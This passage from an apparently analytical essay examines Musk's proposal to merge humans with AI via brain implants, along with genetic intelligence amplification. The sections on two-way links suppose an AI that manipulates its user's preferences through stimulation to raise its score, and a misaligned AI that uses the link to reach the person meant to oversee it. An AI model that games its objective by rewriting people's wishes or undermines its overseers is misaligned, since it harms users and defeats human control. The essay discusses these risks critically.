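The advantage may also have been smaller than the story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade moves from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. He compared the results with those from a roughly equal number of performances by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Many of the computer games allowed more thinking time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams.

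By 2017 a computer playing alone could win a freestyle tournament in which the best human-computer team came third. People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any software. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The engines of the time recommended a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, while Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning one. He writes that engines based on neural networks have since made such discoveries much harder. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

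*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins in the next final, which ended in August 2025. All 10 wins came from the death of one player, and the 10 opponents credited with them shared the title. If people still had much to add, one would expect some to add more than others, and somebody to win a game through play. But the draws don't show that people contributed nothing, since perfect play probably leads to a draw and no engine entered alone.

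In teams of people and chess engines, one of the main human jobs was choosing which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. The economist Tyler Cowen points out in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that a program can now do this too. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero with different strategies, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

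A simulation suggests what went wrong for the human partner. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur chess players, with an engine called Leela. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Maia and a version of Leela about as strong scored 35% and 40% of the available points when each played alone against the same opponent. As a team, they scored up to 50% with a strong chess engine as the manager, 54% with a manager trained only on the results of the team's games, and 80% with an "oracle" that could simulate how the rest of the game would go.

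The researchers then used stronger versions of Leela. Once Leela was far enough ahead, neither realistic manager could make the team better than Leela alone, but the oracle still could. Maia still suggested some valuable moves, but they were rare and hard to pick out. An implant could carry more human suggestions to a machine, but somebody or something would still have to recognise the few good ones.

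### Experiments with human-AI teams

The broadest evidence outside chess comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. The analysis used 370 comparisons, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to writing.

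Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By this measure, teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than about 74% of unaided people. But teams scored 0.23 lower than the better partner working alone, so on average it would have been better to give that partner the whole task.

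The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, with an effect size (g) of 0.46 over the person alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 on the same scale. This weakens the case for merging as a way to keep pace, because merging is meant to help people after machines have overtaken them.

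In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A faster connection would not have helped the hotel-review teams, because calling a review fake or genuine takes only one bit of information and their difficulty was in choosing the right answer.

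There are reasons to be less pessimistic. Teams did somewhat better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. The gain over the better partner was 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons it could have been chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, and few experiments gave each partner a separate part of the job. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

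The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies. A typical one lasted a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. In those conditions, teams outperformed the better partner alone by 0.12, whereas in the rest they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study tested feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

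This matters for implants because their users would have years to learn when to trust the AI. But feedback helps most when the right answer soon becomes clear, and often it doesn't. Someone who approves an AI's plan for a power grid may not find out for years whether the plan was good.

So far, human-AI teams have still done worse than the better partner alone, even with more capable AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when unusual results were left out. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

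A person can still help an AI that is usually better, as long as the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If half of the AI's mistakes are also the person's, both will be wrong in 5%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that scientists and AI systems may share errors because they rely on the same papers, data and assumptions. Connecting people to AI more closely could make this worse if they came to depend on it for their first impression of a problem.

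### How to tell better reasoning from faster control

Webgrid scores and words per minute measure how quickly someone can communicate a choice or a message. A record on either would not show that an implant had improved anyone's thinking.

A test of reasoning would need problems that are hard to solve but have short answers. An answer chosen from eight options takes three bits, which a person can send in well under a second. With no time limit, the speed of the connection would hardly affect the score.

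Volunteers could solve some of these problems with an AI through an implant, and others with the same AI through a screen and keyboard. The AI would also try all of them alone. If people scored higher with the implant than with the screen, the connection would have helped. They would also have to beat the AI alone to show that they were contributing. Otherwise, an implant that only passed on the AI's answers would look like an advance in human reasoning. For a link between two brains, the fair comparison would be the same two people talking for as long as they liked.

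The most convincing result would be if the volunteers used the implant to solve problems that they couldn't solve with the same AI and unlimited time at a keyboard. If the implant only let them finish sooner, it could still be worth having, but it wouldn't have improved their reasoning. The volunteers would also have to repeat the test whenever a better AI came out. In 2017, Edwards was still finding winning moves that chess engines missed, but within a few years new engines had made such moves very rare.

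## Who would be in control of a joined mind

An implant that passed such a test would show that a person and an AI could reason better together, but not whose goals their reasoning served. Musk claims that a link would tie AI to human will, which would require influence to run mainly from the person to the machine. But an implant good enough for merging could also let the machine influence the person.

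### A link that works in both directions

Merging requires a device that writes to the brain as well as reading from it. Wait But Why points out that a whole-brain interface must be able to stimulate any part of the brain in any way, or it couldn't deliver the sights, sounds and ideas that would make people want one. In one of its examples, a surgeon controls a robotic scalpel by thought while her mentors watch through her eyes. If something goes badly wrong, a mentor she trusts can connect his own motor cortex to her hands and take over. The same device would let someone she didn't trust control her hands too.

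Suppose the AI at the other end of the link is misaligned. It would learn more about what she wants, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis it could know that perfectly without changing its own goals. It would also gain access to the person who was supposed to keep it in check.

Carl Shulman, who has long written about the risks of AI, made this objection in a 2023 online comment, *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*. He wrote that it makes little sense to give an advanced AI read and write access to human brains if you don't trust it, and that an AI trying to help would understand people very well through ordinary speech. The link therefore looks mostly unnecessary even if the AI is trustworthy.

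In an intermediate case, an AI tries to do what its user wants but often misunderstands. Better information about the user's wishes would help it. But if it aims to leave its user satisfied, it could also succeed by changing what the user wants.

Russell (2019) describes a simple version of this problem in *Human Compatible*. Social media companies design algorithms to maximise the chance that users click on what they are shown. An algorithm can do this by showing people things they like, or by changing their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell thinks the algorithms have learned to do the second by pushing users towards extreme political views. Researchers disagree about how much this has happened, but the incentive exists either way. Suppose an AI scores higher the fewer unmet wishes its user has. If she has ten, and each takes an hour to fulfil but a minute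 to remove by stimulating her brain, the AI could earn the same score with ten minutes of stimulation as with ten hours of work.

Some advocates look forward to a voluntary version of this. Urban quotes the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, who hopes people will be able to enjoy chocolate cake without eating any, while their bodies get whatever nutrition suits them. The technologist Ramez Naam imagines telling an implant to turn down his sugar cravings.

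These examples weaken Musk's comparison with the limbic system. The craving for sweet food evolved because it got people to eat calories, and Cerf's device would satisfy the craving without supplying them. If AI treated the cortex the way the cortex would treat the limbic system with such a device, people might feel they had what they wanted without actually having it. That could be good in the case of cake, but it would be terrible if the AI made people feel they had understood and approved a plan when they had not.

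A user could partly protect herself by writing down her aims before the operation, then occasionally switching the implant off and checking whether she still agreed with her recent decisions. This would catch influence that lasted only while the device was on, but it could miss changes that built up slowly in the brain itself, as the effects of education or propaganda do.

### Hackers, companies and governments

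Urban himself raised the danger of hacking, in what he called the scariest paragraph of his essay. A hacker might steal memories and thoughts, and in the worst case a terrorist group might recruit millions of people by altering what they think. When Urban asked Musk whether everyone would be able to read his thoughts, Musk said they couldn't unless Urban willed it, just as his mouth doesn't talk unless he wills it. Musk's answer describes how a working implant should behave, but a hacker would try to make it behave differently.

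Urban himself replies that a giant "brain security" industry would grow up to fight the hackers, and that new technology has nearly always helped more people than it harmed. Computer security does work well enough for billions of people to bank online. But someone whose opinions had been altered might think she had simply changed her mind, so she might not complain as she would if money disappeared from her bank account.

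Technology's good average record is also less reassuring if one failure could affect everyone at once. If there were a 1% chance each year that an attacker would take over the software running most of the world's implants, the chance of at least one takeover in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

The company that makes an implant would already have access to it. In a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, Marcello Ienca, who studies the ethics of AI and neuroscience in Munich, says advertisers now have to work out people's intentions from their behaviour, but with brain data they could "look straight into the source". Inbrain is one of the few companies whose devices can change brain activity, which it does to treat Parkinson's disease. The column raises the question of what would stop another company from using the same ability for marketing.

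Today's implants would be of little use to advertisers. Arbaugh's reads the movements he intends to make, which reveals little about what he might buy. Companies could also process brain data inside the device and let users choose who maintains the software. But changing supplier may require another operation, so a dissatisfied user has much less power than a dissatisfied phone owner. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had retinal implants from Second Sight, which had stopped supporting the devices, so users could do very little when one failed.

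The philosopher Susan Schneider doesn't think AI companies should decide what shape the human mind takes. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) calls their ethics boards important but compares them to a fox guarding the henhouse. She wants the public to take part in the decision.

A government might be harder to refuse than a company. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine schools, employers or states making implants compulsory and using them to track people. In the introduction to *Cyborg Mind* (2019), the bioethicist Calum MacKellar warns of outside powers gaining "direct and abusive access" to a person's inner being.

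Such access could make a dictatorship last much longer. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession is a weak point of totalitarian regimes, because a new leader may not share the old one's commitment. The Soviet Union changed course after Stalin died, and China did after Mao died. Many dictators have also fallen when soldiers and officials who had privately stopped believing in them refused to obey. An implant that revealed disloyalty would let a ruler remove such people early, and one that reduced disloyalty might make removing them unnecessary. The ruler could also check the beliefs of possible successors before choosing one.

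No existing device can do this, and governments can already watch people far more cheaply through cameras and phones. The danger would come if nearly everyone in a country had an implant that could read and alter beliefs. Musk wants billions of people to have implants so that nobody can monopolise AI. But if only a few companies could update those implants, whoever controlled the companies would have a new way to control the users.

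### People without implants

If only wealthy people could afford implants, a merger might protect them from becoming like ants to a superintelligence while making everyone else like ants to them. Urban expects prices to fall, as they did for mobile phones. An early model cost almost $9,000 in today's money, and by 2017 more than half the world's people owned a better phone.

The delay would matter more with implants, because greater intelligence helps people gain further advantages. If implants took 20 years to reach everyone, and early users' wealth grew 10% a year faster than other people's, their wealth relative to other people's would increase nearly sevenfold over that time. They might also use their wealth to influence who got the next generation of implants.

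Enhanced people would probably care more about the unenhanced than a builder cares about ants, at least at first, because they would have unenhanced parents, children and friends. But that might not last. *Weak transhumanism* suggests that radically enhanced people might find their earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, and lose their connection to the people they used to be. Someone who no longer cared about her own unenhanced past might care less about others who still lived that way. The paper also raises the concern that unenhanced people could lose moral status relative to "post-persons".

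People without implants wouldn't have to rely only on affection for protection, since they would still have votes, property and useful work to offer. But these are the same kinds of leverage people have over AI today, and they could erode in the same way. As with Cortés, even a modest advantage could be dangerous if the people with it worked together.

### Ability without judgement

In *We have to Upgrade*, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) argues that people should merge with machines because they can't have a good future alongside superintelligent AI unless they become superintelligent too. But he worries about what they would do with the extra power, since he thinks they aren't wise enough to handle the technology they already have. He therefore wants research on brain interfaces to go together with research on trauma, fear and unmet psychological needs. If it works, he writes, people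 might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions.

Ability would be much easier to sell than wisdom. A company can test in an afternoon whether an implant improves memory, but there is no agreed test of whether it makes someone a better president. Buyers might also pay more for an advantage over their rivals than for a greater willingness to compromise with them.

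People often make bad decisions because they are tired, angry or have forgotten something important, and an implant might still help with these problems. People would then act more often on their considered views. That would be good for most people, but a cruel ruler who never got tired or distracted would be worse than one who did. Russell mentions the theory that more intelligent people have more altruistic goals, and suggests that this belief may be related to how its proponents see themselves.

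### Whether the person would survive

Schneider makes the more basic objection that the person who chose to merge might not exist afterwards. Futurism reports that she called Musk's project potential "suicide for the human mind" in a Financial Times article.

Her argument starts from the disagreement among philosophers about what makes someone the same person over time. One theory is that a person is essentially a living brain and body. On that view, replacing enough of the brain with chips would end the person's life, even if the result behaved exactly as the person had. Many supporters of merging instead think a person is a pattern of memories, habits and ways of thinking, which could continue in silicon.

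*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from Schneider's book in Nautilus, tests the pattern theory with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he climbs out of the scanner still dying, while the android begins its life as Jake. Both have his pattern, but they are two different people, so they can't both be him. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person. If the theory also requires a continuous path through space and time, the man in the scanner is Jake and the android is someone else.

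In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers replies with a case of gradual change. He imagines doctors replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After one month, the man still seems to be Dave. The same seems true after each later month, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. Anyone who denies this has to say which month killed him. If the doctors replace one neuron at a time, the critic may have to say that replacing a single neuron killed him.

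The critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave fades away with no exact moment of death. Chalmers accepts that this is possible, but points out that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them. He is reasonably confident that someone would survive gradual replacement. He is much less sure about scanning a brain and destroying it, and says he would hesitate to agree to that.

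Other philosophers doubt that going slowly makes a difference. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that gradual replacement and copying are equivalent for personal identity. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind could move to a computer only if it were an abstract thing, like the text of a book, in which case there could be many copies of a person, as there are of a book. Schneider's position also has trouble with slow change. According to *Artificial You*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, adding continuity to the pattern theory gives no principled line between uploading, which would end a person, and small enhancements, which presumably wouldn't.

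Chalmers's argument is also strongest when the new circuits work exactly as Dave's old neurons did, but nobody would choose that kind of replacement as a defence against AI, because it wouldn't make them any smarter. People who merge want parts that work differently. Chalmers thinks a person could survive that too, as long as each stage is psychologically close enough to the one before, but small changes add up. If each upgrade preserved 99% of someone's memories and character, about 37% would remain after 100 upgrades and less than 1% after 500.

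Ordinary life may change people nearly as much, since an 80-year-old has little in common with the five-year-old she once was. This is a good reason to think a person could survive a slow merger. It is a much weaker reason to accept Musk's claim about control, because the person who survived might want only what the AI had taught her to want.

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. In it, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility", and think sellers of brain enhancements should have to tell customers about the dispute, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

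The objection applies mainly to replacing brain tissue. Neuralink's threads and the AI layer Musk proposes are both additions to the brain. Someone who added a layer and kept her brain would survive even on the theory that a person is a living brain and body, though she could still lose control of what she wanted.

### Russell's objection

Russell thinks the engineering problems may well be solvable. The brain adapts so readily to a robot arm or a cochlear implant that engineers might connect it to computers without ever understanding how the connection works. But he objects that people shouldn't need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology. If they do, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line."

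Musk could agree that building superintelligence would be a mistake and still want the surgery, since he turned to merging only after giving up hope of preventing superintelligence. That reason fails if people can still choose not to build it. While implants are being developed, companies and governments could slow AI development or make AI safer, and neither would require billions of operations.

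Russell would rather build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask questions and accept correction. It would also need good evidence about what people want, and recordings of brain activity might provide some.

### What brain data could teach an AI

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider this possibility in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One proposal is to train AI systems on recordings of brain activity as well as on what people say and do. Another is to work out the brain's "loss functions", the quantities it tries to reduce as it learns.

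Behaviour alone doesn't always show what a person wants. Two people may both order a salad, one because she loves salad and the other because her doctor insisted. An AI that had only their orders as data might infer that both would like salad every day. If their brains responded differently to the food, recordings could help the AI tell them apart.

Early experiments give limited support. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning. Karpov and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used data closer to human values. They trained several small language models on scans of people making moral judgements, but this didn't significantly improve the match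 between the models' internal activity and the brain activity.

Even excellent recordings wouldn't settle what an AI should do. A scan might show a strong craving for a cigarette in someone who desperately wants to quit. To help her, the AI would need to know which desire she would stand by after thinking it over, and it might learn that more easily by asking her.

The research has one great advantage over merging because it only requires reading from brains. Volunteers could provide recordings in a laboratory and then go home, without giving any AI a way to write to their brains. The recordings would still need protection, because a manipulative AI could use them to learn how to persuade people.

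Reading brains might also help with control. Shulman suggests that brain interfaces could let the leaders of the United States and China each check whether the other was telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. This would deal with part of the commitment problem Fearon described, although an honest leader can still change her mind or lose the next election. Both sides would also have to trust the device.

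### Rules on neural data and neurotechnology

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require explicit consent for the use of neural data. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against using it on children and young people for anything other than treatment. The advice on children conflicts with the plans of Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence and, according to Mint, wants to wait to have children until implants can enhance their developing brains. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

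Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete the data it had collected from a former senator.

At least four US states had laws on neural data in force by the second half of 2026, and the laws differ in what they cover.

| State | In force since | What the law does |
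|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive, but only if a company uses it or intends to use it to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Lets people limit how companies use data from the brain or from nerves elsewhere in the body |
| Montana | October 2025 | Extends the state's genetic privacy law to neural data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Treats data from the brain and spinal cord as sensitive |

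A device that read signals from nerves in the arm could therefore fall under California's rules but outside Connecticut's definition.

All four laws are about information taken from the nervous system, whereas the European Union's AI Act also covers attempts to influence it. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Its introductory text gives brain-machine interfaces as an example of a technology that could make such manipulation easier. To enforce the ban against the maker of an implant, regulators would have to show that the device had changed a user's behaviour, which may be difficult if she believes every decision was her own.

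## Genetic and other routes to smarter people, and the time they need

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or electronic means. The genetic methods are the easiest to quantify, because people already differ in intelligence, partly for genetic reasons. Someone born with greater intelligence would also need no implant, so nobody could use one to read or change her thoughts.

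### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and doctors can transfer one of them to the womb. In embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain is

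gain = E(n) × s × r

E(n) is the expected distance of the best of n random draws from a bell curve above the average, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, which is 15 points on IQ tests. The genetic spread among siblings is s, and r is the accuracy of the score, which would be 1 if it ranked the embryos perfectly.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points. This follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ and half of the genetic variation lies within families, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, so a perfect score would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Their simulation of ten million couples gave the same figure. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical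 and a professional job.

A perfect genetic score for IQ didn't exist in 2014 and still doesn't. Benson-Tilsen, who doubted that implants would make people much smarter, cites a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. If genes account for 50% of that variation, the score's accuracy is √(0.12/0.5), or about 0.49, so it would give about half the gain of a perfect score.

| Embryos | E(n) | IQ points gained with a perfect score | IQ points gained with a score that explains 12% |
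|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. The 11th has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far, and the 101st has only a 1 in 101 chance.

Other estimates are similar or lower. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that parents could gain at most about 6 points by selecting from ten embryos. One company reports a genetic score that explains 16% of the variation on a short reasoning test, which would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 6.6 points, but the company keeps part of its method secret.

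Choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score of 2016 would have added about 3 IQ points. But couples typically have about five embryos, according to Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Gwern modelled two groups of real IVF patients, including these losses, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

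The scores may also measure something other than genes for intelligence. In a UC Davis article, the historian of science Emily Merchant points out that researchers often used years of education as a stand-in for intelligence, and that DNA can predict schooling partly because it correlates with family wealth. This matters less for choosing among embryos than for comparing strangers, because the embryos have the same parents and would grow up in the same home. But a score can therefore look more accurate in a general study than it will be for a couple choosing among their own embryos. Scores also tend to be less accurate for people without European ancestry, and according to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies use it.

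Many parents would welcome a gain of four or five points, but it would do almost nothing to close a gap with machines. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* forecast significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, unless scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### Stronger genetic methods

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells would make iterated embryo selection possible. A laboratory would pick the embryos with the highest scores, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. If every round added 5.7 points, nine rounds would add about 50 points in four and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces genetic variation. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would also need many donors, so the child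 would be less closely related to the couple who raised it.

Chromosome selection gains more in a single generation. Suppose a laboratory has two complete sets of 23 chromosomes, all equally important. Choosing the better set gains 0.56 standard deviations, while choosing the better copy of each chromosome separately gains 0.56 × √23, or 2.7, because a good chromosome no longer comes with a bad one that cancels it out. The method was only theoretical when Gwern reviewed it, because nobody could directly read the DNA of a sperm or egg and still use the cell.

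Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that will become one, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. It could add variants that neither parent has. But editors need to know which variants cause a difference, because changing the ones that only sit nearby has no effect. A polygenic score can predict well without distinguishing the two. Each edit also adds very little to intelligence and may damage the DNA elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and he later went to prison for it. He had targeted a single gene, whereas a large change in intelligence would take a great many edits.

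Benson-Tilsen estimates what these methods could achieve if they worked. A score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of √(1/9), or 1/3, with IQ, so raising the score by one standard deviation should raise IQ by a third of a standard deviation. If a laboratory could raise the score by 10 standard deviations, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. A child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 could then expect an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches naturally.

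The estimate assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. Variants that each help a little on their own might do nothing, or cause harm, when thousands of them are combined. The gain would also be smaller if part of the correlation came from family background. A gain of 50 points is well short of Benson-Tilsen's goal of many people 7 standard deviations above average, a level he puts at one in a trillion. To reach that level from an average start, the same score would have to rise by 21 standard deviations.

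The main obstacle is that a cell kept in a dish for months may lack the right chemical marks on its DNA, and an embryo made from it may not develop normally. These marks help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm acquire them as they develop in the body. Benson-Tilsen says that biologists do not fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to produce them.

Animal experiments could show whether a laboratory-made egg leads to a healthy animal, but not what happens to a person whose score is far outside the natural range. The first people to find out would be children, who could not have agreed to the experiment. Benson-Tilsen accepts this drawback and replies that parents could also choose variants for good physical and mental health. That is a reasonable answer for diseases whose genetics scientists understand, but it doesn't help with harms nobody has seen yet.

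Adults can consent, so editing their brains would avoid this objection. But the editing tools would have to reach billions of cells and would miss many of them. Some of the relevant genes are active only in childhood, and adults are past the periods when a brain learns most easily. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would be a very large change for one person, if anyone could do it safely.

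### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a simulation of it on a computer. Engineers could then speed up the simulation, copy it and test changes on the copies.

Progress so far has mostly been in mapping brains. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Researchers used the fly's wiring to build a simplified simulation that predicted which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change as an animal learns. According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know very little about processes that take more than about five seconds, which he considers essential to thinking.

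The essay *Biological superintelligence* presents emulation as a way to avoid the alignment problem, because a copied person would already have human values. This works only if the copy is accurate. Benson-Tilsen expects engineers to fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever makes the simulation run, which could leave a capable mind with distorted values. The deeper parts of the brain, which he thinks matter most for values, would also be harder to model than the cortex.

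Partial success at brain emulation could also be dangerous, because someone who had worked out how the cortex learns, but not how to copy a particular person, could use the discovery to build a better AI. That AI could run on as many computers as its owner could afford, whereas the skull limits how far a genetically enhanced brain can grow.

### Twenty years to grow up

When Urban asked Musk why he had chosen implants over genetics, Musk answered that "Genetics is just too slow" because a child takes twenty years to become an adult. Wait But Why also reports his 2017 forecast that people with no disability would be able to use an implant in about 8 to 10 years, though he said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients.

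His forecast pointed to between 2025 and 2027. In late 2026 Neuralink is only starting its pivotal trial in patients, so healthy people are very unlikely to have its implant by the end of 2027. Ramez Naam told Urban that it might take 50 years, or until about 2067, for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to have one. He said he hoped he was wrong. Both forecasts were about when people without disabilities would get implants, and it could take even longer for implants to make anyone more intelligent.

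A child conceived now through ordinary embryo selection would turn 20 in 2047. If stronger genetic methods took another ten years to develop, the first children to benefit would turn 20 in about 2057, and they would probably need several more years to become good researchers.

For comparison, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) in April and May 2026. It asked about an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters'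 median was 2047.

Multiplying these figures by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On those odds, the strongly enhanced children would have about an even chance of turning 20 before such an AI arrived. That AI would be less capable than a superintelligence, though it might help build one quickly.

The panel's forecasts have been too cautious before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. In the 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the longest software task a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model reached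 that range before the survey closed in May.

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Musk, who runs an AI company, said in July 2026 that AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years. If he is right, a child born that month would be five at most when it happened.

Independent forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked a group of them and found that they generally moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Relying on any forecast to within a decade would be unwise, but a plan that needs 30 years is a poor way to keep pace with something that could arrive in five.

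Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but developing them might take as long. In a *FAQ* on whether genetic methods would come too late, Benson-Tilsen points out that billions of living people already provide data on which genes are associated with intelligence. Nobody has similar data on ways to change an adult brain, and a researcher who tried one might wait a year for a single data point. He says he would probably leave genetics for a project on adult methods as large as the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects those methods to take decades.

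### Smarter people as a way to solve alignment

Benson-Tilsen admits that genetic methods would be almost totally useless if human-level AI arrived within 15 years. He still works on them because, like Yudkowsky and Soares, he wants governments to halt or slow AI development, and he hopes much smarter people could use the extra time to solve alignment or find some other way out of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *If Anyone Builds It* that amplifying human intelligence is no substitute for a halt.

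Benson-Tilsen thinks a halt also needs something like amplification. He compares pausing without looking for a lasting solution to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. Sooner or later someone would break the ban or find a way to build a dangerous AI with fewer computers.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that alignment lacks ideas more than it lacks money. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk.) Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone, so they would have to rely on theory to get alignment right the first time. Tsvibt thinks this makes intelligence unusually valuable.

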